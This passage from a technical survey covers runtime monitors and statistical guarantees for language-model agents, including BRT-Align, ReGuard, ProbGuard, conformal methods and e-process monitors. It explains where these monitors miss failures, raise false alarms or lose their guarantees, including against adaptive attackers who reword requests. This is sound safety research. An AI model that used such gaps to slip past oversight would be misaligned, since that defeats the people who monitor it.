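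On Llama2-7B, the method's main version detected 98.5% of offensive completions and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. SaP flagged almost everything, and RE-Control, another control-based method, flagged almost nothing. On one test set, about 14% of the model's completions were offensive, and at that rate roughly 39% of the main version's alarms would be correct. Averaged over the test sets, the first correct alarm came between tokens 7 and 12, depending on the model.

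BRT-Align can also steer. When the predicted value is too low, it tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest value. For prompts that originally led to offensive text, the share of inoffensive responses was:

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama2-7B | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
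| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

The classifier that supplied the training scores also scored these results, so they do not show how people would rate the responses. Similarity between prompt and response fell for every model. In one example, steering replaced a passage about violence against a child with an inoffensive response that makes little sense, in which the reader is invited to imagine being "a 5000mm snowstorm".

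### Recovering instead of refusing

A state from which failure will follow if nobody intervenes is different from one where failure is unavoidable. A guard that can take over needs to recognise the second kind before the agent reaches it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore define the value of a state as the worst score that the best possible policy would encounter:

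V(z) = max over policies of (min over future times of ℓ)

The score measures outcomes, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. If the value is positive, some sequence of actions avoids failure. The guard, ReGuard, learns an estimate of this value and a recovery policy. It lets the agent act while the estimate is positive and otherwise takes over, since refusing to act would not help in a moving car.

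ReGuard is a fine-tuned Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues compared it with general models that they prompted to keep the car safe, and with two other trained policies:

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading a text description | 77.3% | 18.8% |
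| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The timing of the alarm mattered as much as the recovery policy. Pandya and colleagues trained another guard to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Combining it with a good recovery policy did not substantially improve the success rate, because by the time a crash was one step away, the car often could no longer avoid it.

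ReGuard's estimate was still too optimistic. It approved 99% of actions after which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but rejected only 56% of those after which that policy would fail. A guarantee based on the exact value function does not cover these mistakes.

Other tests gave smaller or less certain gains. In a shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, compared with five for the original small Llama model. Safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64% when ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, and from 26% to 42% when that driver followed only urgent warnings. In both driver tests, ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it.

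Training also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. A driving simulator can measure the distance to an obstacle at every step, but for many agent tasks nobody has a comparable measure of how close the agent is to causing harm.

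## Probability bounds for a whole trajectory

An agent that samples its actions can fail from a state that usually leads to success. When no rule can exclude such failures, the strongest guarantee is a bound on the probability that a whole trajectory fails. Engineers can calculate this bound from estimated step probabilities, combine bounds on separate parts of a system, or test complete runs and count the failures. All three methods assume that future runs will resemble the runs used to make the estimates.

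### Learning a Markov chain from logged runs

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to reach a bad state, given the probability of each move between states. Nobody knows those probabilities for a language-model agent, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate them from logs. Their monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, works as follows:

1. An expert writes yes-or-no tests that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The answers together form an abstract state, so n tests give at most 2ⁿ states.
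2. The program turns each logged run into a sequence of abstract states and counts the moves between them. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, which gives a probability of 16.8%.
3. It adds 1 to the count of every move that is possible in principle, so that a move missing from a small log does not get a probability of zero.
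4. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold θ, it intervenes.

SafetyDrift's forecast uses the same kind of chain, but with fixed risk levels as its states. A chain with three states shows how the calculation works:

| From | To safe | To risky | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Risky | 90% | 0% | 10% |

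"Unsafe" is final. Write F(n) for the chance of failing within n steps from "safe", and G(n) for the chance from "risky". Both are zero for n = 0, and for longer horizons

F(n) = 0.98 · F(n − 1) + 0.02 · G(n − 1)

G(n) = 0.1 + 0.9 · F(n − 1)

Repeating this 100 times gives F(100) ≈ 18% and G(100) ≈ 26%. So about 18% of 100-step trajectories that start in "safe" fail, even though a single step from "safe" never fails.

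Suppose a monitor calculates at every step the chance that a run will stay safe for the next 100 steps, and intervenes when that chance is below 80%. The chance is 82% from "safe" and 74% from "risky", so the monitor intervenes whenever a run becomes risky. About 87% of runs do so within 100 steps, so the monitor would interrupt nearly five times as many runs as would have failed in that time.

ProbGuard can also handle deadlines. For a rule that a car must start within 10 seconds of a green light, it adds a countdown to the state and treats a missed deadline as unsafe. Schneider likewise turned a liveness property into a safety property by setting a maximum waiting time.

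### What the learned chain guarantees

The guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the logged runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for their household tasks.

The number of runs needed is large because small errors in the estimated probabilities of moves can become large errors in the result. If the chance of moving from "safe" to "risky" in the example were 3% instead of 2%, the failure rate over 100 steps would be 25% instead of 18%. The problem is worse for driving, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and the result depends on very rare moves. For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee that needs only 185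 to 1,016 runs but assumes that moves missing from the logs never happen.

Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the results. An ε of 0.1 is also too coarse to measure rare failures, since the true failure rate could be 11% when the estimate is 1%.

More logs would not fix a poor choice of states, because the theorem assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. Suppose half of all tasks never become risky and the other half become risky at 4% of safe steps. A chain learned from both would have roughly the 2% rate above and predict failure in 18% of 100-step runs, but the true failure rates are 0% for one half and 32% for the other. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover such errors.

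The agent must also keep behaving as it did in the logs. ProbGuard collects these logs before deployment and does not update them, but its interventions can put the agent in situations the logs do not contain.

### Household tasks and driving

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on GPT-4o-mini, which carried out household tasks in a simulator. When the predicted chance of staying safe fell below θ, the monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt that named the rule at risk and the evidence:

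| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes but also 82% of task completions. Warning the agent at the same threshold led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5, probably because a false alarm does little harm if the agent can carry on. The warning works only if the model responds to it, and one run in seven was still unsafe with warnings.

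The driving experiment used Apollo, self-driving software that combines neural networks with handwritten control logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave some warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. The false-alarm rates come from separate runs without violations:

| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
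| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The longest warnings, at θ = 0.7, are of little use because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run at that setting. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, which is too late for many manoeuvres.

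### Contracts between layers

A single chain for a whole robot or software system would need too many states. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the system into layers, each with a contract that states what the layer assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, and with what probability.

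Their example is a care-home robot that visits residents. A user layer (U) checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies. An operational layer (O) checks that current conditions, such as lighting and access to rooms, are ones for which the robot is certified. A functional layer (F) keeps its movements safe. Each guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, so the chain rule gives

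P(safe) = P(U holds) · P(O holds | U holds) · P(F holds | U and O hold)

With the illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the robot is safe 85.7% of the time. The formula does not require independence, for the same reason the chain rule for tokens does not.

If engineers know only each layer's overall success rate, they can use the union bound. For rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the probability that all three layers succeed is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 77%. A weak layer limits the whole system. If the operational layer's rate drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the bound falls to 62%, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 73%.

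Bensalem and colleagues also mistake an upper bound for a lower bound. Their formula starts from the union bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which gives 83%. This is an upper bound because it counts runs in which all three layers fail as safe, and their own exact calculation from the same numbers gives 82.6%. That calculation should also agree with the 85.7% from the chain rule, but it doesn't, so the illustrative numbers cannot all be true of one system.

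Actual values for these bounds would be hard to obtain. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so the steps are not independent samples. The layers may also share a language model, and then one misinterpretation can make several layers fail at once. Bensalem and colleagues review statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but find none that handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and shared failures together. They describe their bounds as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

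The random sampling of tokens is less of an obstacle than they suggest. If the model is fixed and each run starts afresh on an independently drawn task, complete runs are independent, however strongly the steps within each run depend on one another. A tester can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by counting failures over complete runs, but won't learn which layer is responsible.

### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

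If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough flawless runs to make this chance at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
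| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Zero failures in 29,956 independent runs thus supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same conclusion. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would pass the zero-failure test only 22% of the time.

Testing complete runs doesn't necessarily take more work than testing individual steps. Suppose a tester wants to show that fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs fail. With the union bound, the tester must show that the failure rate per step is below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 independent steps. Testing complete runs takes 299 runs, or 299,000 steps, and the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

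If failures tend to affect whole runs, the independent unit is the run rather than the step. Observing no failures in 30 runs of 1,000 steps each then rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5% per run, even though the test covered 30,000 steps.

When failures pass through a recognisable intermediate state, testers can study them more efficiently. Suppose 1 run in 100 reaches a risky state, and 1 in 100 of those then fails. In 10,000 runs, there should be about 100 risky states and one failure. If the tester saves those 100 states and restarts the agent 100 times from each, the next 10,000 runs should produce about 100 failures. Restarts from the same state are not fully independent, and this method misses failures that never pass through a risky state.

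Another approach puts a lower bound on how long a model can be sampled before it produces something unsafe. Bensalem and colleagues point to a method by Davidov and colleagues whose bound holds with a chosen probability and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Guarantees for complete texts

When a text generator fails too often to be used as it is, conformal prediction can set a threshold for editing or supplementing its answers so that the result is right with a chosen probability. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new example and the calibration examples would be equally likely in any order. With 99 calibration scores, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so with probability 90% it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score.

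*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to complete answers. The system splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If the system uses the 90th smallest of 99 such thresholds, a new answer will contain no false claims with probability at least 90%, whatever its length.

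This method raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were entirely correct from 30% to 80% on FActScore (a test of factual writing), from 78% to 93% on short factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The edited answers kept most of the original claims. But an empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee alone does not ensure that anything useful remains.

The guarantee also has these limits:

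- It is an average over questions. A system that is always right on easy questions and right 60% of the time on hard ones meets a 90% target if three quarters of the questions are easy.
- With n calibration answers, the method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1). A rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 checked answers.
- The system scores each claim separately, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out in extending the approach to reasoning. This suits a list of facts better than a proof, where deleting one uncertain step can leave the later ones without support.

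The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adds answers instead of deleting claims. It samples whole answers, rejects those that score too low on quality or are too similar to earlier ones, and stops when its confidence score for having at least one acceptable answer is high enough. It uses calibration data to choose the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence. In one test, on radiology reports, a report is acceptable if its findings match an expert's.

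The user still has to work out which answer is acceptable. Calibration may also find no thresholds that meet the target. For example, if a model can never write an acceptable report for 10% of X-rays, no number of samples will give a 95% chance of success.

### Why covering each token is not enough

Conformal methods can also produce a set of candidate tokens that contains the right next token with probability 1 − α. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, extend such sets to whole sequences. At each step, their method keeps every partial sequence whose score passes a threshold for that step. The correct sequence of L tokens survives all the steps with probability at least

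(1 − α)ᴸ

The experiments used sums with answers of up to 5 tokens and chemical reactions with products of up to 50 tokens. At 95% coverage per step, the bound on coverage for the whole sequence is 77% for 5 tokens and 8% for 50.

The true coverage is close to this bound when there is plenty of calibration data. The method sets each threshold using only the calibration sequences that passed the earlier thresholds, so each step removes about 5% of those that remain. Covering 90% of 50-token sequences would require 99.8% coverage at each step, which means keeping many more candidates. *CoVeR* (2025) likewise splits the chance of missing the right sequence into a weighted sum of single-step terms, so that it can control errors on rare tokens separately.

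These results concern sets of sequences. A model that writes a single text has to pick one token from each set, and coverage does not guarantee that it picks the right one. Calibration also uses prefixes of the correct sequence, whereas a model that has made a mistake continues from text containing that mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore conclude that coverage guarantees for tokens cannot be converted into correctness guarantees for texts.

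### Tests that stay valid at every step

The conformal methods above evaluate finished answers. A monitor that checks an unfinished run at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, and ordinary statistical tests do not account for this. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees if someone can look at the data and stop at any time.

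An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the run is in fact good, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the monitor decides to stop. Ville's inequality then says that, for a good run,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the monitor stops as soon as the e-process reaches 1/α, and that this happens with probability P. The expected value of the e-process at stopping is at least P/α but cannot exceed 1, so P is at most α. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses this bound to decide when a model can stop reasoning, since it holds however often the monitor checks the e-process.

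One way to build an e-process is to compare how likely the observations are in bad runs and in good ones. Suppose a checker gives a warning on 10% of the steps in good runs and 30% in bad ones, independently at each step. Each warning multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. In a good run, the average multiplier is 0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · 0.78 = 1, as required. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. Three warnings at the start are enough to trigger the alarm, and a typical bad run triggers it after a little over 20 steps.

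Real checkers give scores that depend on one another, and nobody knows their exact probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs. Because an estimated ratio may not be a true e-process, the paper sets its threshold without Ville's inequality. It records the highest value the ratio reaches in each successful calibration run and chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This method treats each whole run as one observation. It needs at least as many successful runs as the formula for flawless tests requires, which is about 30,000 to limit false alarms to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

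They tested the method on six datasets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they set a lenient limit of 40% on false alarms:

| Monitor | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

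*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from the estimated ratio. A single threshold on the raw score, calibrated over whole runs, was competitive with E-valuator on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. For one model, a version of E-valuator that relied directly on the e-process exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate both when the limit was 5% and when it was 10%.

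The two teams also disagree about speed. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator ended failing runs sooner than the alternatives, while Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. Schirmer's team averaged only over the failures each monitor caught, which favours a monitor that catches obvious failures early and misses the rest.

The quality of the score mattered more than the statistical method. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong mathematical solutions when the score came from a dedicated checker, and about half when it came from the model's own token probabilities.

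A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms, so such a limit does not bound missed failures. If 10% of runs fail and the monitor catches 78% of those, 2.2% of all runs fail unnoticed, but the 78% is a measured rate with no guarantee. Both teams note that the same methods can limit missed failures instead, using calibration runs that failed. Such runs may be scarce when failures are rare.

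Some systems restart the test when the text changes character. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) gives the j-th segment an error budget of 6δ/(π²j²). For δ = 5%, the budgets are 3.0%, 0.8%, 0.3% and so on, and they never total more than 5%. By the union bound, the probability of an error anywhere in the text is therefore at most 5%. Unlike Ray's budget of δ/H per step, this one does not require knowing the horizon H in advance.

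### Adaptive users and changed models

A failure rate measured on a fixed distribution of prompts is a poor guide to how often a model will fail for a user who searches for failures. Suppose a model always fails on the same 1 in 20,000 prompts. It may well pass a test for a rate below 1 in 10,000. Someone who tries 10,000 random prompts still has a 39% chance of finding one that causes a failure, and can then reuse it every time. A user who learns from each attempt will usually need far fewer attempts.

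Bensalem and colleagues cite a measurement of this effect in which leading models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted domain under ordinary conditions, but 71% when someone had reworded the requests to deceive them. Barrier steering was likewise much less effective against attacks that adapted to it. More ordinary calibration data would not help, because an attacker's prompts are not exchangeable with that data.

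Changing the model has a similar effect. The structure of a set of contracts carries over to a new model, but Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers have to estimate every probability again from fresh runs. Even a small change can matter for rare failures. If the old and new distributions over whole trajectories differ by 1% in total variation distance, an upper bound of 0.01% on the old model's failure rate guarantees only an upper bound of 1.01% for the new model. Small changes per token can add up to far more than 1% over a long text.

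Choosing a model by its test results can invalidate the bound too. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to evaluate models while labelling only some of the test outputs, assumes the model is fixed before anyone draws the test data. Its intervals remain valid if testers look at the results early, but not if developers use those results to change the model. Suppose developers try 20 versions that all fail 1% of the time, test each on 299 new runs, and release the first one with no failures. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%.
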